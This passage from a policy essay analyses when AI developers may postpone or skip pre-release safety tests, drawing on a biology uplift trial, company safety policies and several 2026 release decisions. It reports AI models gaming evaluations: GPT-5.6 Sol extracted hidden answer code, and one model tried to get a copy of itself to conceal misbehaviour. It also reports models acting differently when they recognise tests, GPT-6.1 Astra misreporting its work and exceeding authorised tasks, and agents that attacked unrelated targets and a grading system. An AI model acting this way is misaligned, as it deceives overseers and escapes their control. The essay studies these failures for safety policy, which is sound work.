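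Collman and colleagues anticipate the objection that critics would attack any number a company published. They reply that the purpose of publishing the number is to invite such criticism. They also suspect that an honest calculation would make continued development look reckless. Their argument for publishing works only if the company publishes its assumptions as well as its overall estimate. An internal estimate of 1 in 100,000 with no explanation reveals very little and gives a regulator nothing to correct.

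### Using estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk estimates to set capability thresholds in advance, so that no one has to trust a precise figure when an AI model is released. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how rising capabilities would affect that risk, and use the results to choose the thresholds and the safeguards that apply above them. The developer tests each new AI model and compares its capabilities with the thresholds.

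The survey by Parry and colleagues can illustrate the procedure. Suppose a regulator will accept an annual probability of 0.7% for a major human-caused outbreak. According to the median respondent, the risk reaches this level when a quarter of novices succeed at the laboratory tasks with AI help. The regulator could set the threshold at that success rate, or lower for a safety margin. In practice it would probably limit the increase in risk due to AI rather than the total risk, but the method would be the same.

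In the survey's first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or more, which was above the limit even before any new model arrived. For those who put it at 0.005% or less, a fourfold increase would still leave the risk far below the limit. The regulator would have to choose a threshold despite this disagreement, which is why Koessler and colleagues say that estimates should inform the choice but not determine it.

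However, the regulator would make that choice in advance and in public, for all developers. A company with a finished model would find it harder to adjust the estimate to suit its launch date. The regulator could also revise the threshold after a new trial or a better survey, without reopening every release decision.

Koessler and colleagues see other benefits in deciding on acceptable risk first. It makes companies less likely to rationalize whatever risk their latest product carries, helps direct safety spending to where it would reduce risk most, and avoids writing particular safeguards into rules before anyone knows which work best. But they also note that general-purpose AI is useful as well as dangerous, so someone has to decide how to weigh the benefits against the harms and how to treat the uncertainty in both. Better forecasting cannot settle these choices, because they are partly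 political.

Under this scheme, the company in the six-week case would still have to run its biology test before release, because without a result it would have nothing to compare with the threshold. If estimates became more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would support using them more directly in release decisions. They think regulators are the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they encourage companies to start experimenting with their own limits.

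## Experiments, evaluations and what pre-release tests reveal

The case against postponing a test is weaker if the company would learn little from it beyond what its risk estimate already provides. In the worked example with the wide estimate, testing before release is worth the $50 million delay only if the test catches at least about 23% of dangerous models. Evaluators can't easily measure that share for a real test, because they have no collection of catastrophically dangerous models to try it on. But they can look at how precise past tests were and whether anyone changed a decision because of them.

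### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence on biology comes from the trial whose results Parry and colleagues asked people to forecast. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off.

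For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made is not known to cause disease. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2% of that group) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three.

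The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people get further through the tasks, though they rarely helped them finish.

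Because so few participants finished, the researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, the true multiple has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and the probability that language models help at all is about 86%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison the researchers had planned, because they chose the analysis after seeing the low completion numbers.

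### What the null result permits

A null result means that a study found no statistically significant difference, which is weaker than finding that no difference exists. On the primary endpoint, the trial is compatible with language models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the improvement only 36% of the time.

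The trial still rules out some larger effects. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the upper 95% limit on what the models added to the success rate at about 7 percentage points. So, at least for novices with eight weeks to learn, the mid-2025 models appear to have added less than the extra 10% in the AI scenario of Righetti, a senior author of the trial. Based on the counts, the true success rate with language models was probably between about 1.4% and 13%. That range is well below 25%, the success rate for which the median respondent to Parry and colleagues' survey estimated a 0.7% annual risk of a major outbreak.

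A developer could therefore have justifiably said in late 2025 that models of that generation were unlikely to turn many novices into capable virologists within two months, but not that the models gave no help or would help trained biologists just as little.

A range of 1.4% to 13% is still wide. It spans a factor of nine, as much as the invented company's analysts allowed for a single step before any test. But the median forecast for this group had been 27%, five times the actual result. The real forecasters' error was larger than the invented analysts had allowed for, and the trial was useful mainly because it corrected the central estimate.

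The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the participants had only four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practised users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

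The result is also hard to apply to newer models. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last laboratory session, and two new models came out while the trial was running. To rely on the result, a company releasing a model in late 2026 would have to assume that a year of progress had made little difference in the laboratory, and a new test would check that assumption.

### Three measurements of one model

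Evaluators can also test the right model and still fail to get a usable number. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that included the model's time horizon on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

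| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is close to the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an existing model, and that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five working years. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

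Each scoring method has a drawback. Counting an attempt as a failure because the model stole the answer may understate its ability, since it might have been able to do the task without stealing. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, of which it had few. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. Measuring reliability requires even more data. In another note that month, METR (2026) said that measuring the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

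METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A developer that wanted to postpone a test could point out that METR relied on the kind of indirect evidence that was available before its evaluation began.

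But the evaluation also produced information that extrapolating a trend could not. METR observed the cheating directly, and OpenAI told it about internal incidents in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These findings are relevant to how much freedom the model should have and how closely it should be monitored, although they do not give a time horizon.

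The evaluation was only partly independent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. According to METR, this review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The evaluation gap

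The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Tests can overstate or understate how capable a model is in practice.

The biology trial is an example of a model looking more capable on a written test than in practice. OpenAI's o3, which had matched top virologists on such a test by April 2025, was one of the models available to participants. Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests may overstate the help novices get because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A company that relied only on the written test might have unnecessarily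 added safeguards or delayed a release.

The more dangerous error is for a model to look safer in the test than it is in use. According to the Safety Report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The press release for the report, published by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can change their behaviour accordingly. Tests often look artificial, with an unusually tidy computer system or a question much like those in published benchmarks. If a model behaves more cautiously when it notices these signs, evaluators may wrongly assume that it is equally cautious in real use.

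Repeating the test would not solve this problem. More participants would have narrowed the interval in the biology trial because much of its uncertainty came from chance. But if a model recognises a test every time, more runs only measure more precisely how it behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves after release.

METR faced this difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed substantial awareness that it was being evaluated. METR still found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts at concealment, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell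 whether a model was behaving better or just hiding its misbehaviour better, and a traditional pre-deployment evaluation does not give them that access.

### A release stopped after testing

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

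The model had improved in other ways. It was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and preventing unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. A company that measured only how much work the model completed might have seen a straightforward improvement.

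This case weakens the argument that an update to an existing model needs less testing. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, in two safety evaluations that Jain did not name publicly. Although the version number suggests a modest change, a risk estimate based on the assumption that the new model was as safe as its predecessor would have been wrong about the behaviour that stopped the release.

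If OpenAI had released the model first and tested it later, it could have cut off access after the bad results, but until then people would have been using a model that sometimes went beyond its instructions and gave misleading accounts of its work. Some of the effects, such as deleted files or messages sent to customers, might have been hard to undo.

The decision is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. The reported failures concerned the model's behaviour, and none of the reports claims that it could have helped someone build a weapon. Nobody knows how much harm its release would have caused. The accounts rely on a *Wall Street Journal* report and Jain's own description, so outsiders cannot check the tests or the standard OpenAI applied. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after incidents during evaluations in July, and it might otherwise have accepted the same results.

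Tests can also change a decision without giving a clear answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, even though their tests had not shown that the models were dangerous.

### What failed, passed and unrun tests license

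How much a test result should change a risk estimate depends on the quality of the test. Suppose the company starts with the wide estimate, which has a mean of about 2.2%, and the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. The table shows, for each result, the probability that the model is dangerous. If the company does not run the test, the probability stays at 2.2%.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Probability after a failed test | Probability after a passed test |
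|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 27% | about 0.5% |
| 40% | about 15% | about 1.4% |
| 10% | about 4% | about 2.1% |

A failed test is a good reason to hold the release, strengthen safeguards and investigate, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous. Even with the best test in the table, nearly three out of four failures would be false alarms, because dangerous models are rare in this example. A second test using a different method could help separate false alarms from real dangers.

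A passed test supports a lower risk estimate only to the extent that the test can detect dangerous models. Collman and colleagues argue that evaluations give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since a later user may succeed where evaluators failed. They criticise developers' safety frameworks for treating measured performance as the most a model could do, and for neglecting false negatives, in which a test misses a real danger.

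A developer therefore needs to argue that its evidence shows the risk is low, and reviewers may not accept that argument. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk could still be very low even if METR is right.

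A test that hasn't been run gives no reason to raise or lower the risk estimate. The company can still act on its earlier evidence, but it cannot say that evaluators found no problem, because they never ran the test. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon falls between a completed test and one that was never run. The company should treat the time horizon as unknown but take account of the cheating METR observed.

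### Better tests and false assurance

Supporters of required testing can reply that a weak test is a reason to build a better one, but a developer could not reasonably repeat a more sensitive version of the biology trial before every release. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a similar trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many participants as the original. Each would again need about eight weeks in a laboratory.

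Evaluators can learn more from the same number of people. Hong and colleagues learned more by recording how far participants got than by counting only those who finished. A regulator could also commission a large trial every year or two and use it to calibrate shorter tests. If a quick laboratory exercise predicted success in the full trial, developers could repeat it with each new model. The calibration would need regular updates because it would become less reliable as models changed.

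METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that evaluators examine more than the finished model. They would also look at incidents inside the company, whether its internal AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Much of this evidence builds up during development, so evaluators could start before the model was ready for release. That would reduce the delay and make it harder for a model to hide dangerous behaviour than it would be in a short test. However, the company would have to give outsiders much more access.

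The counterargument is that, until better tests exist, a weak test can give false assurance. Suppose a company believes its test catches 80% of dangerous models when it really catches 10%. After a model passes, the company will estimate the risk at about 0.5%, when its estimate should still be about 2.1%. It may then remove safeguards it would have kept without the test.

Researchers in other safety-critical industries know this problem well. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A badly made safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. They argue that developers cannot call a system safe just because they found no problems at the point of deployment. Aircraft are safe to fly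 because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and testing is only one step in that process.

Lawmakers could make false assurance worse by writing a weak test into law. The Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. A law could require developers to test for a particular danger and leave the method to a regulator who can update it. Developers would be less certain how to pass, but less likely to spend years preparing for an obsolete test.

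A weak test can give false assurance, so a pass should be interpreted with care. This is only a limited reason to postpone the test, because a company that skips it may be just as overconfident in its own risk estimate. If the company instead classifies the model as high-risk as a precaution, it still needs to test before release whether the extra safeguards work.

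## What developers and governments have done when tests were unfinished

Companies have added safeguards before their tests were finished and have decided that some models didn't need the full test. Both decisions rely on an estimate of risk, and companies have made them mostly under safety policies they wrote themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with a published policy. Nine of those policies cover when or how often the company evaluates its models.

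### When company policies call for a test

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a new model needed a comprehensive one. Staff ran automated tests on the model and compared it with the last model that had been comprehensively assessed. The new model needed a comprehensive assessment if its effective compute, which counts more efficient training methods as well as extra computing power, was at least four times higher, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If a model was below both limits, the policy stated that "no further testing is necessary", though the officer in charge of the policy could still order a comprehensive assessment.

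Anthropic could not avoid the test by releasing many small updates, because the comparison was with the last fully tested model. If each update raised effective compute by 50%, the third would bring it to about 3.4 times the tested model's level, and the fourth to about 5.1 times, passing the fourfold threshold for an assessment. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses elsewhere as an illustration, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first.

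The fourfold limit was in effect a risk estimate made in advance. Anthropic assumed that a model with less than four times the effective compute of a tested one was unlikely to have crossed a capability threshold. That assumption fails if an ability appears suddenly, but Anthropic at least made it before there was a particular model to sell.

Other developers also use a quick check to decide whether a longer one is needed. The table gives the rules as METR recorded them in December 2025.

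| Developer | When the fuller evaluation is due | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | Quick tests that put the model below both limits |
| OpenAI (version 2) | For every frontier model it plans to release, and for other changes with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | A judgement that an update has no such chance |
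| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | At the first release of a new frontier model, and for later versions with meaningful new abilities | Benchmarks that show no material change |
| Meta | When a first round of tests shows sufficient ability | A low result in the first round |
| Microsoft | When early indicators show frontier abilities | Low indicators, checked at least every six months |
| G42 | When preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous ability | A lower score than another developer's model that is definitely below the threshold |

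All six policies allow the fuller test to be skipped, not just delayed, if a preliminary judgement finds that the risk is low. OpenAI and Google DeepMind always assess new frontier models, so in their policies this applies mostly to updates. But updates can also have unexpected results, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also does not define "plausible" numerically.

G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, has the most lenient rule. If its model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than a model that another organisation has tested and found safe, G42 presumes that its own model is safe. This presumption saves money and is probably right for a model far behind the frontier, but it relies on another organisation's test and on the assumption that a model with lower benchmark scores gives less help with dangerous tasks in practice.

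Each of these checks involves measuring the new model, unlike an unsupported claim of low risk. They come closer to the EU code's treatment of models that are "similarly safe or safer". Their weakness is that they rely on quick tests to identify the models that need longer ones, and quick biology tests are no longer good enough to do that.

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three successive stages: research in sealed environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI accepts that this slows releases.

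### What Anthropic put in place of its triggers

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, has no trigger based on compute or elapsed time. Anthropic instead promises a Risk Report on all its released models every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis.

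Anthropic used to have to test its model after a measurable change, but now it has to provide an explanation after a change it judges to be significant. The company may well test as thoroughly as before, and it promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, including through capability evaluations. But a comprehensive assessment is no longer due on a certain date, so outsiders can't tell when one is late.

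Anthropic has also narrowed its promises to wait. Earlier versions of its policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3 commits the company to delay only for models that could dramatically speed up AI research, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors or every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

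One reason for the change was competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is stronger against a long unilateral pause than against a six-week test, which would lose a company some sales but rarely make it fall behind the frontier.

Another reason was that some test results were inconclusive. In announcing version 3, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but these results are not enough to show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies might settle the matter, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

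The old two-step procedure worked while models failed the quick tests, because a failure supported a low risk estimate. Once models pass them, a developer has no quick evidence for a low estimate, and the case for skipping or delaying the longer study is much weaker. Anthropic's difficulty with slow studies is real, but it is a reason to start them earlier or find faster ones.

Critics objected to the loss of firm commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy is designed around flexibility. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the safety goals in the accompanying roadmap are not hard commitments, although Anthropic concedes that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

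Anthropic gave up tests fixed in advance because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, according to its change log, which goes back to 2023. It also found that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. A company could keep its methods flexible for these reasons and still fix the point by which it must finish testing.

### Safeguards before certainty

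A developer can also respond to the same uncertainty with precautionary classification, treating a model as if it had crossed a risk threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) connects them with the release that month of Claude Opus 4, whose system card reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. The safeguards included filters on users' inputs and the model's outputs, and better protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic later explained that some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, and that it had applied the safeguards when it did not know whether a model had crossed it.

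In March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model set off an early warning for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Google forecast that a revision in the next few months might reach the actual threshold, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues welcome Google's disclosure of this but find it "chilling" that Google alone decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do.

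In February 2026, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. Its framework requires robust safeguards before release for models at that level, and also during development for models at the next level, "Critical".

GPT-6 Astra was a test of this arrangement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited "preliminary evidence" that it might have. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

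The precaution was justified in this case. OpenAI issued its warning 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. If it had waited for certainty before tightening its controls, its staff would have been working with a Critical model under weaker protection. However, Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%.

These companies all used a doubtful estimate to justify adding safeguards sooner, whereas a company that postpones a test uses one to justify releasing sooner. Uncertainty strengthens the case for safeguards but weakens the case for postponing the test. In the worked example, if extra safeguards cost $10 million and prevented half the harm from a dangerous model, they would be worth adding if the mean probability that the model is dangerous exceeded 0.2%. The mean is 0.38% under the narrow estimate and 2.2% under the wide one, so both justify the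 safeguards, the wide one by a much larger margin. Only the narrow estimate justifies postponing the test.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a company classifies a model as dangerous and it turns out to be harmless, the company has spent money and annoyed some customers, including biologists whose legitimate questions its filters blocked. It can relax the safeguards once the test is complete. If the company postpones the test and the model turns out to be dangerous, it may be unable to undo the harm.

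A developer might combine the two and argue that, because it already has the stricter safeguards, it doesn't need to finish the capability test before release. In the wide case, this works only if the safeguards prevent more than about 72% of the harm, the same share that a late alarm would have to prevent. The developer would have to finish testing the safeguards before release to know that they do.

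Precaution also works only where the safeguards exist and a company can afford them. Anthropic found ASL-3 feasible at reasonable cost but warns that stricter levels may be impossible for one company. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A developer that could not rule out a danger requiring that level of security would have no adequate safeguard to adopt early, so it would have to hold back the model or accept the risk.

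Unresolved tests are also less persuasive to others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it convince governments and competitors to act, but it often did not know whether it had crossed one, so its case to them was weak. A developer that always applies the safeguards may also lose interest in finding out whether they were needed, although the answer would help it prepare for the next model.

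### Late and inconclusive tests

The clearest admission of a late test also comes from Anthropic. In October 2024, after a year under its original policy, the company reviewed its own compliance and found a few lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its public record of updates. It had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval the policy then allowed. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. The evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned.

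Anthropic said the extra three days let its teams improve their methods and produced better evaluations. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk and that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

The company thus excused imperfect tests with a low risk estimate made afterwards. This seems reasonable for the delay, because three days in a three-month cycle is trivial and Anthropic's account gives no indication that it released a model early as a result. The missing techniques were a bigger problem. Omitting them could have made a model look less capable than it was, and the estimate that this hadn't happened relied partly on the same evaluations. Outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic chose to report them, so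 its record cannot be compared fairly with that of a developer that publishes no such review.

Anthropic responded to a missed deadline by doubling the time allowed. That may have been the right decision, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one. But a deadline does little to restrain a developer that can extend it whenever it proves inconvenient. If a regulator granted the same extension after hearing the same explanation, the public would have more reason to trust the decision.

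By 2026, inconclusive tests had become a bigger difficulty for Anthropic than late ones. In February, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developers, close to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

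Anthropic was applying precautionary classification to its documentation. Writing the report exposed its reasoning to criticism in a way that merely stating the model was below the threshold would not have, though it did not make the model safer. Such criticism is useful, as METR showed that same year when it found that another Anthropic risk argument was inadequately supported.

### When the test is dangerous

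In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the evaluation caused damage. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents occurred at other companies, including his own, Anthropic. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July and released a new model, Claude Opus 5, the next day.

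The timing is suspicious, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic postponed a test. Evaluators could have finished testing Opus 5 before the halt, which did not cover biology or alignment tests. Anthropic would have postponed a test only if cyber evaluations it had planned for Opus 5 were still incomplete on 23 July. In that case, it would have postponed them because testing was unsafe, not because it had estimated a low risk.

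Anthropic's scaling policy would probably not have stopped the release even then. Version 3 sets four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks, although the previous version had covered cyber operations. Under the revision in force from 8 July, the analysis that Anthropic must produce when releasing a much more capable model also concerns weapons, misalignment and automated research, not cyberattacks. This conclusion would not apply to a cyber test promised in Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework.

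An unsafe test is a good reason to stop testing until the set-up is secure. Whether the company should also delay the release depends on what made the test unsafe. If evaluators gave an ordinary model internet access by mistake, the problem is mostly with the test. If the model broke out of an environment that they had reasonably expected to hold it, the escape is an alarming finding about the model and the most important result so far. The company would be ignoring that result if it released the model while the test was on hold.

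Evaluators often test a model without its usual safeguards, so the version that customers get may be much less dangerous. But customers also connect models to the internet and set them long tasks, often with less supervision than evaluators provide during a test. To justify release by pointing to the safeguards, the developer would need evidence that they stop the behaviour seen in the test, which it could gather in a sealed environment.

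Waiting for such an environment makes the delay more expensive. If securing the test took three weeks, the total delay in the worked example would cost $75 million instead of $50 million. A company with the wide estimate should still wait, because testing first would avoid harm worth far more than $75 million.

The waiting time should also fall as secure facilities become routine. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and isolates them on virtual machines. It tests this containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. A company that has built such a system can use it for every later model, so it would find it hard to justify a second delay by saying that the tests are unsafe to run.

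### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 that an untested claim of danger can also stop a release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report based on Bleeping Computer, Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 but has extra protections that block or redirect sensitive questions about hacking, biology and chemistry. Anthropic offered the less restricted Mythos 5 only to vetted government cyber defenders and research partners.

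On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The government cited national security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer.

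Anthropic disputes the government's evidence. It says the order was based on a possible, limited way around Fable 5's safeguards that officials had described to it only orally. It examined a demonstration and says it found only minor flaws that were already known. It accepted that it had to obey the order but argued that the same standard would halt every new model in the industry. The government did not publish a systematic evaluation, so outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the bypass, and the company had an obvious interest in making it sound minor.

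The government lifted the controls on 30 June. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. The quoted phrase does not show what the officials found or what had changed in 18 days. Fable 5 returned to general use, while Mythos 5 returned only to a vetted group of American organisations.

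Acting before a full test may have been reasonable. At the prices in the worked example, an 18-day suspension costs about $21 million, which is worth paying if it has more than about a 0.2% chance of preventing a $10 billion catastrophe. Officials with a credible report of a serious bypass might reasonably have thought the chance was higher. The real cost was probably larger, because customers around the world lost a model they had begun to use, but a short suspension could still have been justified.

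The government should, however, have used the time to find out how serious the bypass was. Evaluators could have measured how often it worked, how much dangerous help it unlocked and whether other public models gave the same help. A suspension with a fixed end date and a published result would have given Anthropic findings to respond to and other developers a standard to meet. Without these, nobody outside the government could tell whether the order had prevented a disaster or disrupted customers needlessly.

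A political dispute made this worse. In March, the Defence Secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was challenging the label in court. A regulator in open conflict with a company has even more need for evidence that others can check, though the dispute doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith in June.

### Release to a limited group

A company can also give a model to a small group while tests continue. This still counts as a release, so a required pre-release test would come late for that group. The case for such a limited release depends on whether vetting the users removes enough of the risk.

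Limiting an early release to certain customers has to remove a lot of the harm to make the release worthwhile. Suppose the company in the worked example, with the wide estimate, offers the model early only to customers who account for 10% of its sales. It recovers $5 million of the $50 million it would lose by waiting. Testing first would avoid about $177 million of harm, so the early release is worthwhile only if these customers account for less than about 2.8% of that harm. A random tenth of the customers would not meet this condition, and a group selected only for its willingness to pay might do even worse.

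Early access is easier to justify for defenders of computer networks. If it prevented $100 million of damage, as in the example of the power grid and the bank, the company could accept a group that accounted for up to 59% of the harm. Anthropic used this reasoning in April 2026, when it gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences. This is an imperfect precedent for postponing tests, because Anthropic had already concluded that the model's hacking abilities were too powerful for the public when it restricted access.

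An earlier Anthropic rule is more relevant. From October 2024, the company required a model under ASL-3 to pass intensive red-teaming before general release. For internal use, safety testing and release to sufficiently trusted users, it required access controls and monitoring instead. The evidence required therefore depended on who would use the model. The rule relied on Anthropic's judgement of who was trustworthy, and an attacker who stole a trusted user's password would get the same access.

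With Fable 5, the public and the vetted group used the same underlying model, and only safeguards separated them. A reliable way past those safeguards would have given the public much of what Anthropic meant to reserve for its partners. A developer that relies on safeguards to separate the two groups therefore needs to finish testing those safeguards before releasing the public version, even if other tests can wait.

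Limiting outside access also does not limit a model's use inside the company, where the Hugging Face incident began. Under its policy, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed before. OpenAI has responded to the July incident by monitoring all internal uses in which its models have access to tools.

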